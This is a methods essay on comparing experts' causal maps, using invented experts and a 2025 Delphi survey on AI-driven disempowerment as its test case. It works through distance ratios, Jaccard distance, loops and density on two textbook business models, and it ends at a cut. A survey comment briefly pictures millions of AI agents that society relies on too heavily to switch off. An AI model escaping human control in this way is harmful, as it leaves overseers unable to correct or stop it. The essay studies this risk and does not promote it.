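# Comparing experts' causal maps to find the links they dispute, with AI-driven disempowerment as the test

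## Causal maps and the ways two experts can differ

A causal map is a diagram of what one person believes causes what. Each arrow joins two concepts and means that the person believes a change in the first changes the second. Since the 1970s, political scientists and management researchers have drawn these maps from documents, interviews and questionnaires, and have compared them to see how people who deal with the same problem reason about it differently. The method looks promising for dangers that build up slowly and through many causes at once, such as AI-driven disempowerment. This is a gradual loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in the roles that gave them influence, for instance as workers whom employers could not do without.

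Suppose that Ruth and Tom, two invented experts, put the chance of AI-driven disempowerment by 2050 at 40% and 5%. Nobody can tell from these numbers what they disagree about. Ruth may expect AI to take over most paid work while Tom doubts it. They may agree about work but disagree about whether people without economic weight can keep control of a government. Or Tom may accept every step of Ruth's argument but expect a political backlash that she has left out. The estimates would be the same in all three cases, but each disagreement would take different evidence to settle.

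### A survey of 272 experts

Asking more experts does not remove the difficulty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 risks. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each one, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" future without further measures against AI risks, and once for a future with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations. Harm counted as catastrophic if it exceeded a million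 deaths or $100 billion in losses, or if it was comparable but intangible, such as global democratic collapse.

Three of the 24 risks are closely related to disempowerment. Power centralization is the concentration of power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful AI. Its mean chance of catastrophe was 18.0% under business as usual (95% interval 12.1% to 24.8%) and 11% with mitigations. The mean for the inequality and unemployment risk was also 11% with mitigations. Loss of human agency and autonomy is the closest to disempowerment by definition, since it covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems whose decisions diminish human control. Its mean with mitigations was between 5% and 10%, since all 24 risks stayed above 5% and only five others exceeded 10%. Nearly half the panel, 127 people, claimed expertise in loss of human agency and autonomy, compared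 with 80 for power centralization and 66 for inequality.

According to MIT's project page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey is meant to find out which risks matter most, how severe they could become and who is responsible for addressing them. The ratings serve that aim, but they are much less useful for explaining why one panellist rates power centralization high and another rates it low. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several of the reasons for this.

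The same score can stand for different events. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may have pictured different causal pathways to the same threshold of harm. A panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the loss would already count as catastrophic, even though this could happen on the way to a flourishing future. Another panellist who gave the same figure for inequality might have been picturing a permanent loss of workers' bargaining power. Saeri and colleagues also deliberately kept their description of the mitigations brief, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

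The panellists' written comments are more informative about causes. On loss of agency, one expert feared that people will hand their decisions to tools owned by two companies, losing the ability to think critically and giving the owners more influence. Another expected people to lose track of millions of interacting AI agents that society depends on too heavily to switch off. A third blamed cheap attention capture, sticky defaults and lock-in, held users primarily responsible, and put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or 5% with mitigations. Although these experts were commenting on the same category, they would presumably spend a safety budget on different things.

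The survey also had no place to record how one risk affects another. Saeri and colleagues say that some risks, such as disinformation and distrust of institutions, overlap or interact but had to be labelled separately to fit their categories. For the same reason, the study's press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), includes the researchers' warning against adding the separate probabilities into one overall figure. These interactions are a large part of the argument about disempowerment. One panellist described mass job losses leading to falling tax receipts, government deficits and civil unrest, while a few companies gained influence. This causal chain crosses several of the 24 categories and appears only in the comments.

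Experts' severity ratings differed most in how much probability they gave to catastrophe, and power centralization was among the risks with more disagreement. Saeri and colleagues write that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. As a next step, they suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate their dispute together. The opponents first have to find out which causal claims they dispute.

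### Concepts, links and the link matrix

Ruth and Tom could start by writing down what they think causes what. *Aggregated Causal Maps* (Nadkarni and Nah, 2003) defines a concept in a causal map as any variable, factor or issue. It helps if the concept can rise or fall. Each arrow from a cause to an effect is a link. A link's sign is positive if the effect rises when the cause rises, and negative if the effect falls. A link may also have a weight, which combines its sign with the strength a person gives it. On a scale from -3 to +3, -3 means a strong negative effect and +1 a weak positive one.

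In this small example, Ruth's map has three concepts: AI's share of paid work, workers' bargaining power, and the strictness of the rules on AI. She thinks that workers lose bargaining power as AI takes on more work (-2), that workers with more bargaining power get stricter rules (+1), and that stricter rules reduce AI's share of work (-2). The same beliefs fit in a table with one row and one column per concept.

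| Cause (row), effect (column) | AI's share of work | Bargaining power | Strictness of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of work | – | -2 | 0 |
| Bargaining power | 0 | – | +1 |
| Strictness of rules | -2 | 0 | – |

This table is a link matrix, and a 0 in it means that Ruth drew no link. A drawing is easier to take in, but a computer can process a matrix and calculate numerical indicators from it. *Comparative Causal Mapping and CMAP3 Software in Qualitative Studies* (Laukkanen, 2012) gives this as a main benefit of the format.

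With n concepts there are n(n - 1) possible links, because each concept can affect every other one. Three concepts allow 6 links, 12 concepts allow 132, and 50 allow 2,450. If each of Ruth's six cells can hold any whole number from -3 to +3, there are 7^6 = 117,649 possible maps of these three concepts alone. Quite a few of them could lead to an estimate of 40%.

Tom's matrix differs from Ruth's in one cell. He expects voters who see AI taking over jobs to demand rules against it, so he draws a link of +2 from AI's share of work to the strictness of rules, where Ruth has a 0.

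Causal maps record experts' beliefs, which may be wrong. Laukkanen argues that inaccurate beliefs deserve as much study as accurate ones because people act on both. A researcher can compare two experts' maps to find where the experts disagree, but needs other evidence to decide who is right.

### The sign of a chain and of a loop

Ruth's map contains a chain from AI's share of work, through workers' bargaining power, to the strictness of rules. A positive link passes a change on in the same direction, and a negative link reverses it. Two reversals cancel out, so the sign of a chain is the product of the signs of its links, each written as +1 or -1. This product equals (-1)^m, where m is the number of negative links, so a chain is negative only when m is odd. Ruth's chain has the sign (-1) × (+1) = -1. In her view, more AI at work reduces workers' bargaining power, which leads to laxer rules.

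A feedback loop is a chain of links that returns to its start, and its sign is also the product of the signs of its links. Ruth's third link closes her chain into a loop with the sign (-1) × (+1) × (-1) = +1. AI takes on more work, workers lose bargaining power, the rules become laxer, and AI takes on still more work. The loop is reinforcing because the initial change leads to more change in the same direction. The same loop would amplify a fall in AI's share of work, so "reinforcing" does not mean harmful.

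Tom accepts this loop and adds a shorter one, in which more AI at work brings stricter rules and stricter rules reduce AI's share of work. The shorter loop's sign is (+1) × (-1) = -1, so it is balancing, which means it counteracts the change that started it.

The signs of the links are not enough to predict how Tom's map behaves as a whole. AI's share of work affects the rules through a direct positive link and through a negative chain that includes bargaining power. The net effect depends on how strong each path is and how fast it works. Multiplying the weights around a loop measures its strength only if the researcher has shown that a weight of 2 is twice as strong as a weight of 1. On most rating scales, a 2 is only stronger than a 1, so the products of +4 for the reinforcing loop and -4 for the balancing loop do not show that the two cancel out.

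A loop keeps its sign when a concept in it is replaced by its opposite, which is useful for comparing maps. If Tom had written "laxity of rules" instead of "strictness of rules", every link into or out of that concept would have changed sign, even though his beliefs were the same. His loops would have kept their signs, because a loop enters each concept by one link and leaves it by another, and the two reversals cancel. So if two experts give a link opposite signs but agree on the sign of every loop through it, the wording of the concepts is the first thing to check.

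### What can differ between two maps

Ruth and Tom differ over a single link. Other pairs of experts can differ in more ways, some of which are easy to confuse.

- They may include different concepts. An expert who never thinks about tax receipts cannot draw the chain from job losses to government deficits, whatever he would think of it if someone asked him.
- They may include the same concepts and draw different links between them, as Ruth and Tom do.
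- They may agree that a link exists and give it opposite signs. Ruth might think that AI advisers make voters easier to steer, and Tom that the same advisers help voters see through politicians. Both would then draw a link from AI advice to voters' control over government.
- They may agree on the sign and differ on the strength. A gap between +1 and +3 can matter a great deal if the link is part of a loop, and hardly at all if it leads nowhere important.
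- They may work at different levels of detail. Where Ruth has one arrow from AI's share of work to bargaining power, a colleague might draw a chain through job vacancies and the threat of strikes. The two matrices then look different although the beliefs may be the same. One repair is to collapse a chain X → Y → Z into a single link X → Z, a step that the software firm Causal Map (2026) lists among the procedures of the management researcher Colin Eden and his colleagues. The sign rule supplies the sign of the new link. The cost is that any disagreement about Y disappears with it.
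- They may have different loops. Ruth and Tom agree on five cells out of six, which sounds like near-total agreement, and yet only Tom's map contains anything that could slow the process down.

### What an empty cell means

Ruth's matrix has a 0 in the cell where she and Tom differ, and a 0 is hard to interpret. Ruth may have considered whether job losses lead to stricter rules and concluded that they don't. The idea may never have occurred to her. Or she may be a labour economist who leaves voters' reactions to political scientists.

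She and Tom disagree about the link only if she considered it and rejected it. If she did not think of it, Tom can mention it, and she may well add it to her map. If she regards it as outside her subject, she has no view for Tom to argue against, although her 40% must still rest on some assumption about how voters will behave. Subtracting one matrix from the other gives a difference of 2 in all three cases.

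Gaps of this last sort are probably common. Nadkarni and Nah observe that in complex domains an expert often knows only a small part of the subject, and disempowerment spans economics, politics and culture. Saeri and colleagues allowed for this in their survey by having experts rate the severity of only the risks they knew, and by offering a "Don't know" option in the questions on vulnerability and responsibility. Causal maps can allow for it too, with separate codes for "no effect", "not considered" and "outside my subject". Someone then has to ask the expert about every cell, which is easy with six cells but tedious with 132.

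### Fixed lists and free drawing

To ask experts about every possible link, a researcher has to list the links beforehand. Fixed-list maps work this way, and every expert rates the same links. An expert who sees no effect can say so, and the researcher can compare two experts' matrices cell by cell. But the experts can disagree only about things the researcher thought of. Nadkarni and Nah describe this approach as answering the question "Does the expert knowledge contain what I expect it to contain?"

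In a free-drawn map the person chooses the concepts and links, often by talking in an open interview from which the researcher later extracts causal statements. Links that nobody anticipated can turn up this way. The researcher must then judge whether Ruth's "union power" and Tom's "workers' leverage" are the same concept, and a wrong judgement creates a disagreement or hides one. Laukkanen recommends checks on this coding, such as showing the results to respondents or having a second person code the same text. (The way of drawing also affects how many links a map contains, which complicates comparisons between studies.)

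As a compromise, respondents can choose from a shared pool of concepts. Laukkanen says the pool typically has 45 to 55 concepts, from which each respondent picks perhaps 10 to 12 and then considers the links between them. Nobody has to guess which terms are synonyms. However, the maps stay small, and Laukkanen questions whether a pool drawn up in advance represents what respondents think about at all. Empty cells also remain ambiguous, since a concept that Ruth passed over may have been unimportant to her or merely less important than the twelve she picked.

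Free-drawn maps are the older kind. Laukkanen traces causal mapping to *Structure of Decision* (1976), in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod set out to describe the beliefs behind political leaders' decisions. The maps were based on documents, including verbatim minutes of meetings, so the concepts came from what the decision-makers themselves had said. According to Causal Map's overview of the field, the analysis mainly treated each map separately and sometimes included the signs of indirect effects. In a study of the Utrecht Jazz Orchestra published a year later, Bougon, Weick and Binkhorst instead used interviews to arrive at a fixed list of factors. They asked respondents which factors were linked and with what sign, then compared the individual maps and combined them into an average map.

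A reader can follow one leader's map by eye. Management researchers, who took up the method at about the same time, had to compare many maps because they wanted to know which beliefs a group of managers shared, or how a chief executive's thinking had changed over the years. Twenty experts with 12 concepts each produce 2,640 cells, too many to take in by eye. Numerical indicators, which Laukkanen describes as a means of summarising and comparing maps, reduce these cells to a few figures.

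Nadkarni and Nah recommend free elicitation for new and ill-defined domains, where no accepted body of knowledge exists from which to draw up a list of concepts. Disempowerment is surely such a domain, but comparing maps numerically requires common concepts. They combined the two approaches by interviewing eight decision-makers about whether to adopt a company-wide software system, turning each interview into a map, merging the maps, and checking the result with structured questions. A researcher could adapt this to Ruth and Tom by interviewing them separately, listing every link that either of them drew, and asking both to rate the whole list. Ruth would then have to say what she thinks about voters' reaction to job losses, and if she still answered 0, Tom would know that they disagree.

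## The distance ratio, tested on two models of one business

Once Ruth and Tom have rated the same list of links, a researcher can calculate the distance ratio between their maps. This is the sum of the absolute differences between their ratings, divided by the largest sum the scale allows. It is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps that differ as much as possible. Ruth's and Tom's matrices differ in only one cell, by 2. Each of the six cells is rated from -3 to +3, so two people can differ by at most 6 per cell, or 36 in total. Ruth and Tom's distance ratio is therefore 2/36, or about 0.06.

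The approach goes back to the early 1990s, when few researchers had tried to measure causal maps. In *Measuring Differences Between Cognitive Maps*, Langfield-Smith and Wirth (1992) proposed several ways to compute the difference between two maps and illustrated them with an example from management. They wanted to compare different people and to track how one person's beliefs change over time.

Markóczy and Goldberg (1995), in *A Method for Eliciting and Comparing Causal Maps*, refined the comparison. They set out a repeatable procedure for drawing the maps, arguing that a systematic comparison requires it. They also made researchers state the choices that rest on judgement, such as which concepts to offer people and how to interpret missing information, a choice that matters a great deal.

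### The formula and its settings

Schaffernicht and Groesser (2009), in *What's in a mental model of a dynamic system?*, write out the distance ratio formula, following Markóczy and Goldberg, and apply it to two models of a growing business. The formula has five parameters.

| Parameter | What it settles | Value they state |
|---|---|---|
| α | Whether a concept may have a link to itself (0 allows it, 1 rules it out) | 1 |
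| β | The highest weight on the scale | 1 |
| ε | Whether links can have both signs (2) or only one (1) | 2 |
| δ | How much to add when two people give a link opposite signs | 0 |
| γ | How to count cells that involve a concept from only one map | 2 |

Suppose the maps share s concepts, while u concepts appear only in the first map and v only in the second. With self-links ruled out and both signs possible, the formula becomes:

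distance ratio = summed differences / [(2β + δ) × s(s - 1) + 2s(u + v) + u(u - 1) + v(v - 1)]

The denominator is the largest sum the differences could reach. There are s(s - 1) cells between shared concepts, and each can differ by as much as 2β, from the strongest positive weight to the strongest negative one, plus δ. The other terms count the cells in which only one person could have drawn a link, because the other person's map lacks at least one of the concepts. Each of these adds at most 1. The formula leaves out links between a concept found only in the first map and one found only in the second, since neither person could have drawn them.

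For a cell between two shared concepts, the difference is |a - b|, where a and b are the two weights, plus a penalty δ if the weights have opposite signs. Without this penalty, a disagreement between +1 and -1 counts as much as one between +1 and +3, although the first pair of experts disagree about the direction of the effect and the second pair only about its size. A researcher who thinks direction matters more can set δ to 1, which raises the first difference from 2 to 3.

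The parameter γ is harder to set because the right value depends on what a missing concept means. If γ is 0, the calculation ignores all cells that involve an unshared concept, which makes sense if nobody asked one of the experts about the concept. If γ is 1, each link that someone drew to or from an unshared concept counts as a difference of 1 and empty cells count as 0, so leaving out a concept is treated as saying that it has no effects. If γ is 2, every cell that involves an unshared concept counts as 1, even if it is empty in the map that has the concept. The reasoning is that a person who lacks a concept has no view on any of its links.

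On a wide scale, missing concepts add relatively little to the sum even when γ is 2. If weights run from -3 to +3, opposite strong views about a shared link add 6, while a strong link to a concept that the other expert never thought of adds only 1.

### Managers' beliefs in five Hungarian companies

This method was developed because of a dispute in management research about whether managers' backgrounds are a good guide to their beliefs. Many researchers used age, sex, education or nationality as stand-ins for beliefs because such data are easy to get. For her doctoral thesis, Markóczy studied managers at five companies in Hungary that western companies had recently bought. She spent about 90 minutes mapping each manager's beliefs, then looked at which managers had similar beliefs. She checked, for instance, whether the Americans saw strategic issues alike, and whether the women, the bilinguals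 or the engineers did.

In *From demography to cognitive measurements. A personal journey*, Markóczy recalls that the relation between personal characteristics and beliefs was "extremely weak". Belonging to the department that the restructuring favoured mattered far more. Markóczy's published study of the same setting, *National Culture and Strategic Change in Belief Formation* (2000), reports that this effect was greater than that of all other individual characteristics, including nationality.

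The finding about departments also supports the method. If the maps had shown no pattern at all, the most likely explanation would have been that causal mapping produces noise. Markóczy makes the same argument, noting that the same procedure showed almost no relation for nationality but a consistently strong one for the favoured department.

It is less clear why people in the favoured department thought alike. They may have come to believe what suited their interests, or the new owners may have favoured a department whose people already shared their view of the business. *Consensus formation during strategic change* (Markóczy, 2000) followed three organisations through a major change in strategy and found that the initial agreement lay less among top managers than within an interest group that benefited from the change. The consensus then grew more in the number of people who shared it than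 in strength. A researcher who maps experts' views on AI-driven disempowerment would therefore benefit from recording each expert's employer.

Ordinary statistical tests assume independent observations, but distances between people are not independent. Forty managers make 780 pairs, and each manager appears in 39 of them, so a single manager with eccentric views makes 39 distances large. A common solution is to reassign the managers' characteristics among them at random thousands of times and see how often chance produces a pattern as strong as the real one. Markóczy mentions that some of the tests for one of her papers ran for several days.

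She later doubted that all this effort was worthwhile. In *Measuring cognition is not exotic*, Markóczy and Goldberg agree with other researchers who called their method "complex and tedious", and say that this puts it mildly. Their main objection is that a causal map contains nothing deeper than reported beliefs, which a well-designed questionnaire can often collect more easily. This is a fair warning to anyone who hopes that maps will uncover hidden reasoning. It matters much less when comparing experts link by link, since a list of links that every expert rates is already close to a questionnaire.

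### Two models and three distances

Schaffernicht and Groesser tested whether the distance ratio gives sensible results for models with feedback loops. They took two diagrams from John Morecroft's strategy textbook and imagined that two people had drawn them after reading different accounts of a growing firm. No real respondents took part, which helps here because readers can check the numbers against diagrams whose meaning is clear.

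Model A is the simpler one, with 8 concepts and 11 links. Demand leads the firm to expand its sales efforts, which brings more demand. Growing demand also worsens the firm's performance, customers notice, and demand falls. The firm can invest in capacity, but if it gets used to poor performance and lowers its standard, it sees less need to invest. Model B is much the same but more detailed, with 13 concepts and 17 links. It replaces the single concept of growing sales efforts with a chain from revenue through the sales budget and hiring to the size of the sales force, and it adds an order backlog and delivery delays.

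Schaffernicht and Groesser treated concepts as the same where they saw a direct correspondence, for example between "demand" and "customer orders". This gave six shared concepts: demand, performance, performance as customers perceive it, the performance standard, investment in capacity, and capacity. Two concepts appear only in Model A and seven only in Model B. The models share three links, each with the same sign in both: from customers' perceptions to demand, from investment to capacity, and from capacity to performance. Of the 22 unshared links, 8 appear only in Model A and 14 only in Model B.

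The paper reports a distance ratio of 22/203, or 10.84%, and concludes that the models are highly similar. Recalculating from the printed matrices gives three other values, depending on γ.

| Cells that involve an unshared concept | Summed differences | Largest possible sum | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored (γ = 0) | 4 | 60 | 0.07 |
| Count if someone drew a link (γ = 1) | 22 | 212 | 0.10 |
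| All count (γ = 2) | 156 | 212 | 0.74 |

The six shared concepts have 30 cells between them, and each can differ by up to 2, so the largest possible sum is 60, as shown in the top row. The models differ by 1 in four of these cells, which gives a sum of 4. Another 152 cells involve a concept that only one model contains, and they raise the largest possible sum to 212. The two models have 18 links in these 152 cells. Adding the 18 links to the sum of 4 gives 22, and adding all 152 cells instead gives 156.

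Schaffernicht and Groesser state that they set γ to 2, but their difference matrix counts only links that one of the models contains, which corresponds to γ = 1. Their denominator is also 203, while the general formula gives 212. They appear to have subtracted the self-links of the nine unshared concepts twice when simplifying the formula, which accounts exactly for the difference. This hardly changes the ratio, since 22/203 and 22/212 are both about a tenth. The treatment of unshared concepts matters far more, because with γ = 2 the same two models would have been rated as very different.

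Neither 0.10 nor 0.74 is the true distance. With γ at 2, the unshared concepts alone contribute 152/212 = 0.72, so the ratio would be 0.72 even if the two models agreed completely on all 30 shared cells. With γ at 1, the ratio is low, but a comparison of the links shows that this has little to do with agreement.

### Link overlap

Schaffernicht and Groesser also tried an alternative, the closeness method. It merges the two models into a reference network that contains every link in either model, then divides the number of links in each model by the number in the reference network. They counted 24 links in the reference network and obtained 46% for Model A and 71% for Model B. The correct count is 25, because Model A has 11 links, Model B has 17, and they share 3. The printed reference matrix is missing one link from performance. Using 25 lowers the results to 44% and 68%.

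These percentages are a poor measure of how similar the models are to each other. If Models A and B had no links in common, the reference network would contain 28 links, and the models would still score 39% and 61%. A model always resembles a network that includes all of its own links, and a larger model resembles it more.

Comparing the models directly is more informative. The three links they share make up 27% of the links in Model A and 18% of those in Model B. The two models contain 25 distinct links between them, so the overlap is 3/25, or 12%. Subtracting the overlap from one gives the Jaccard distance, a standard measure in network research, which is 22/25 = 0.88.

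So one measure puts the models close together and another puts them far apart. Schaffernicht and Groesser attribute the disagreement to the distance ratio including concepts and signs, while the closeness method includes only links. But signs make no difference here, because the three shared links have the same sign in both models. The distance ratio of 0.10 and the Jaccard distance of 0.88 both count the 22 unshared links, but the distance ratio divides them by 212 and the Jaccard distance by 25. Almost all of the apparent similarity comes from cells in which neither model has a link.

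### Why sparse maps look alike

This effect is not limited to the two business models. Suppose two experts use the same list of n concepts and give weights between -1 and +1, with no extra penalty for opposite signs. Each map has N = n(n - 1) cells, and the two maps can differ by at most 2 in each cell, so the denominator is 2N.

In any cell, the difference |a - b| cannot exceed |a| + |b|. Each of these absolute weights is at most 1 if the expert drew a link there, and 0 otherwise. If the experts drew L1 and L2 links, the summed differences therefore cannot exceed L1 + L2, and

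distance ratio ≤ (L1 + L2) / 2N = (L1/N + L2/N) / 2

L1/N and L2/N are the densities of the two maps, the share of possible links that each expert drew. The distance ratio cannot exceed the average of the two densities. The same bound holds on a scale from -3 to +3, because the highest weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

If two experts each draw 20 of the 132 possible links between 12 concepts, each map has a density of 0.15, so the distance ratio between the maps cannot exceed 40/264 = 0.15, however much the experts disagree. The table shows cases where every link has a weight of +1 or -1. The right-hand column divides the summed differences by the 40 links the experts drew.

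| Two maps of 12 concepts with 20 links each | Distance ratio | Difference per link drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0 |
| 10 links in common, with the same signs | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Links and signs placed at random | about 0.14 | about 0.92 |
| No link in common | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Same 20 links, all with opposite signs | 0.15 | 1.00 |

Two experts who disagreed about the direction of every effect would get a distance ratio of 0.15, which a reader who expects the ratio to run from 0 to 1 would take for close agreement. To reach 1, both experts would have to draw all 132 links at full strength, with opposite signs on each. Simpler measures have the same problem. *The HIM glocal metric and kernel for network comparison and classification* (2012) describes the normalised Hamming distance, which is the share of cells in which exactly one of two unweighted networks has a link. It reaches 1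 only if each network has exactly the links that the other lacks, so two sparse networks cannot come close to 1.

The bound distorts comparisons between groups that draw different numbers of links. Kumbure (2018), in *Examining cognitive maps using distance ratios, performance evaluations and fuzzy consistency*, applied distance ratios to 431 maps by students in a business simulation to measure how diverse their teams' thinking was. In such research, a team whose members draw few links will tend to look more united than one whose members draw many. Members may draw few links because they agree on a few essentials or because they are in a hurry.

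### Dividing by the links people drew

*Statistics of High-Throughput Characterization of Microbial Interactions* (2022), a work on networks of microbes, offers a general principle for such cases. *Statistics of High-Throughput Characterization of Microbial Interactions* (2022) holds that a link missing from both networks should not make them count as more similar. For causal maps, this suggests dividing the summed differences by the summed absolute weights of the two maps, as in the right-hand column of the table:

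difference per link drawn = Σ|a - b| / (Σ|a| + Σ|b|)

If all weights are +1 or -1 and the experts share a list of concepts, this measure equals the distance ratio divided by its upper bound. It runs from 0 to 1 however sparse the maps are. Unlike the Jaccard distance, it also reflects opposite signs and differences in strength. For Ruth and Tom, whose absolute weights add up to 5 and 7, it is 2/12 = 0.17 instead of 0.06. For the two business models it is 22/28 = 0.79, where 28 is the total number of links in the two models, with the three shared links counted twice.

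This remedy also has drawbacks. *Network comparison and the within-ensemble graph distance* (2020) shows that the Jaccard distance between random networks approaches 1 as they become very sparse, because they share almost no links. If every pair of experts scores between 0.9 and 1, the measure cannot show which experts are relatively close. In *Tracking network dynamics* (2018), the Jaccard distance showed that bacterial networks from the same patient resembled each other, which the Hamming distance had failed to show. For brain networks, however, the Jaccard distance was almost the same between all samples, and there was no significant grouping of patients (p = 0.61).

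Some empty cells are also worth counting. Suppose Ruth and Tom both considered whether AI advice makes voters easier to steer, and both decided it has no effect. They agree about something that other experts dispute, and dividing only by the links they drew ignores this agreement. But an empty cell can also mean that nobody thought of the link, so the right denominator depends on how the researcher collected the maps. If experts worked through a fixed list and explicitly answered "no effect", these answers belong in the comparison, at least for links that somebody on the panel considers real. If they drew their maps freely, most empty cells don't record a judgment that the link has no effect.

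### Comparison with chance

Another way to interpret a distance is to ask what two people would score if they placed their links at random. Climate researchers use this idea when they compare networks of correlated weather data. *Complex networks in climate dynamics* (2009) gives the expected share of differing cells for two random networks of density ρ. A cell differs if the first network has a link there and the second does not, or the other way round, which gives

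ρ(1 - ρ) + (1 - ρ)ρ = 2ρ(1 - ρ)

With 12 concepts and 20 links in each map, ρ is 0.15 and the expected share of differing cells is 26%, or about 34 of the 132. The maps share about three links by chance. If signs are random too, about half of these shared links have opposite signs, and the distance ratio is about 0.14. A ratio of 0.08 between two experts is therefore well below chance, while 0.14 is about what chance would produce, although both look small.

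For maps with weights, a computer can find the reference value by reshuffling. It moves each map's weights to randomly chosen cells and calculates the distance between the two reshuffled maps. After several thousand repetitions, the researcher can see what proportion of the reshuffled pairs are at least as close as the real pair. If the proportion is 1%, chance is an unlikely explanation for the resemblance.

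In the business example, there are 30 possible links between the six shared concepts, of which Model A includes 6 and Model B includes 4. If the links were placed at random, the expected number in common would be 6 × 4/30 = 0.8. The models have three in common, and the probability of three or more is about 2%. The overall overlap is only 12% because most links involve concepts that the models don't share. Among the concepts they do share, the models agree more often than chance would predict.

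Beating chance is easy, though. Both models come from one textbook chapter, and anyone who knows business would draw an arrow from investment to capacity. Experts on AI would also agree on some obvious links. A stricter test would keep the number of links into and out of each concept and reshuffle only which concepts they connect, so that two experts would not score as similar merely because both draw many arrows from AI capabilities. Even this test would show only that the experts have something in common, not which disagreements matter.

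### Comparing loops

Schaffernicht and Groesser's main criticism is that all of these measures ignore feedback loops. They identify the same four loops in both models, with the same signs. The printed signs show that the growth engine is reinforcing, because sales efforts bring demand and demand pays for more sales efforts. The customers' response to poor performance is balancing, and so is investment in capacity, which restores performance when it drops. The floating goal is reinforcing because when performance drops, the firm lowers its standard, invests less, and performs even worse.

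At this level, they conclude, the models are almost the same, since Model B mostly describes the same loops in more steps. The diagrams give the same impression. Their conclusion is reasonable, but they based it on the distance ratio of 0.10, which is poor evidence for it. Two models of unrelated businesses with the same numbers of concepts and links could never have scored more than 28/212 = 0.13, even if the same six concepts had matched.

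The distance ratio can fall even when two models' explanations become less alike. In the printed matrices, deleting the link from growing sales efforts to demand in Model A removes its growth engine. Model A then no longer explains why the firm grows, while Model B still does. But the deleted link was one of the 22 unshared links, so the summed differences fall to 21 and the distance ratio falls from 0.104 to 0.099, which indicates slightly more similar models.

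Schaffernicht and Groesser judge the loops to be the same by matching them by meaning. They acknowledge that the models would share none of the four loops if matching loops had to contain identical concepts. They also set aside a loop between the order backlog and the rate at which the firm fills orders, because it follows simply from filled orders leaving the backlog.

Counting every closed chain in the printed list of links gives four loops in Model A and seven in Model B. Besides the backlog loop, Model B has two long loops that the paper does not name. One runs from orders through backlog, delivery delays, investment and capacity to filled orders, and then through revenue and the sales force back to orders. The other follows the same route but also passes through the firm's target for delivery times. These loops exist because the sales budget in Model B depends on orders the firm has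 filled, while sales efforts in Model A depend on demand alone. The models therefore have different implications for growth, since a firm with too little capacity would run short of money for its sales force only in Model B.

### Maps with different levels of detail

Sparse maps make the distance ratio too small, but differences in detail increase it. *Mental model comparison*, a conference paper on current methods, notes that intermediate concepts exaggerate the distance between elements of two maps. Model A has one arrow from demand to performance, while Model B connects them through the order backlog. The models therefore have three unshared links, although both show that demand affects performance.

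*Making Mental Models of Dynamic Systems Comparable* gives a systematic procedure for collapsing chains. The researcher selects concepts at a similar level of detail, then collapses the paths between them, combining delays and weights as well as signs. A later article, *Mental models of dynamic systems are different*, illustrates the procedure with data from nine participants.

A simple version of this, applied to the business models, compares only the six shared concepts and the signs of the links between them. Model A is left with 8 links and Model B with 12. All 8 of Model A's links now appear in Model B, five with the same sign and three with the opposite sign. The difference per link drawn falls from 0.79 to 10/20 = 0.50.

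Two of the three conflicts over signs come from the wording. Model A has a "performance standard" where Model B has a "target delivery delay", and a higher standard means a shorter delay. Reversing this concept in Model B removes both conflicts and lowers the difference to 6/20 = 0.30. The third conflict is over the link from performance to what customers perceive, which is performance in Model A and delay in Model B. Reversing that concept only moves the conflict to the next link, because in Model A's printed matrix demand drops when customers perceive better performance. The minus sign there is probably misplaced.

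Collapsing paths can remove loops from the comparison. Model A's growth engine runs from demand to sales efforts and back. Sales efforts are not among the six shared concepts, so the collapse reduces the loop to a link from demand to itself, which the formula excludes. *Making Mental Models of Dynamic Systems Comparable* guards against this by also keeping the concepts needed to preserve loops.

Schaffernicht and Groesser later developed a method with separate ratios for three levels of comparison, published in *A comprehensive method for comparing mental models of dynamic systems* (2011). *The SEXTANT software* (2014) describes an element distance ratio for concepts and links, a set of loop distance ratios for individual loops, and a model distance ratio for the models as a whole. The software automates the calculations so that researchers can use the method on large samples.

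Keeping the levels apart is clearly worthwhile for Ruth and Tom, because a distance ratio of 0.06 doesn't show that only Tom's map has a balancing loop. The loop is easy to see with three concepts, but larger maps soon have too many loops to list. Twelve concepts with every possible link would form 119,481,284 loops. Real maps have far fewer links, but researchers still have to decide which loops to compare, and two researchers may decide differently.

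## Density and centrality in maps drawn by different groups

Researchers often compare different groups' maps using density, which summarises a whole map in one number, and centrality, which ranks the concepts in it. Both take far less work than listing a map's loops.

Density, which also limits the distance ratio, is the share of possible links that a person drew. For L links and N concepts,

density = L / [N(N - 1)]

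Ruth drew three of the six possible links, so her map has a density of 0.50. Tom drew four, which gives 0.67. (Researchers who allow a concept to affect itself divide by N² instead.)

Centrality also takes the weights into account. A concept's outdegree is the sum of the absolute weights in its row of the link matrix, which gives the total strength of the links leaving it. Its indegree is the same sum for its column, which gives the total strength of the links entering it.

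outdegree of concept i = Σ|w_ij|, summed over all concepts j

indegree of concept i = Σ|w_ji|, summed over all concepts j

centrality = outdegree + indegree

Because centrality depends on the weights of the links, a concept with one strong link can be more central than one with two weak links. AI's share of work is the most central concept in both Ruth's and Tom's maps, with a centrality of 4 in hers and 6 in his.

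Researchers often take a dense map as a sign of a complex view, in which most things depend on one another, and a central concept as one the person considers key. Density is only one of many measures of complexity, and a map can score high on one and low on another. *The importance of eliciting stakeholders' system boundary perceptions for problem structuring* also lists the number of concepts, the number of links, the links per concept, and the number and length of loops. Eden, Ackermann and Cropper (1992) argue in *The analysis of cause maps* that there may be no general way to analyse maps, because researchers code them by so many different conventions, and that the meaning of a result depends on the purpose of the study and the theory behind it.

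### Thirteen couples and a dam

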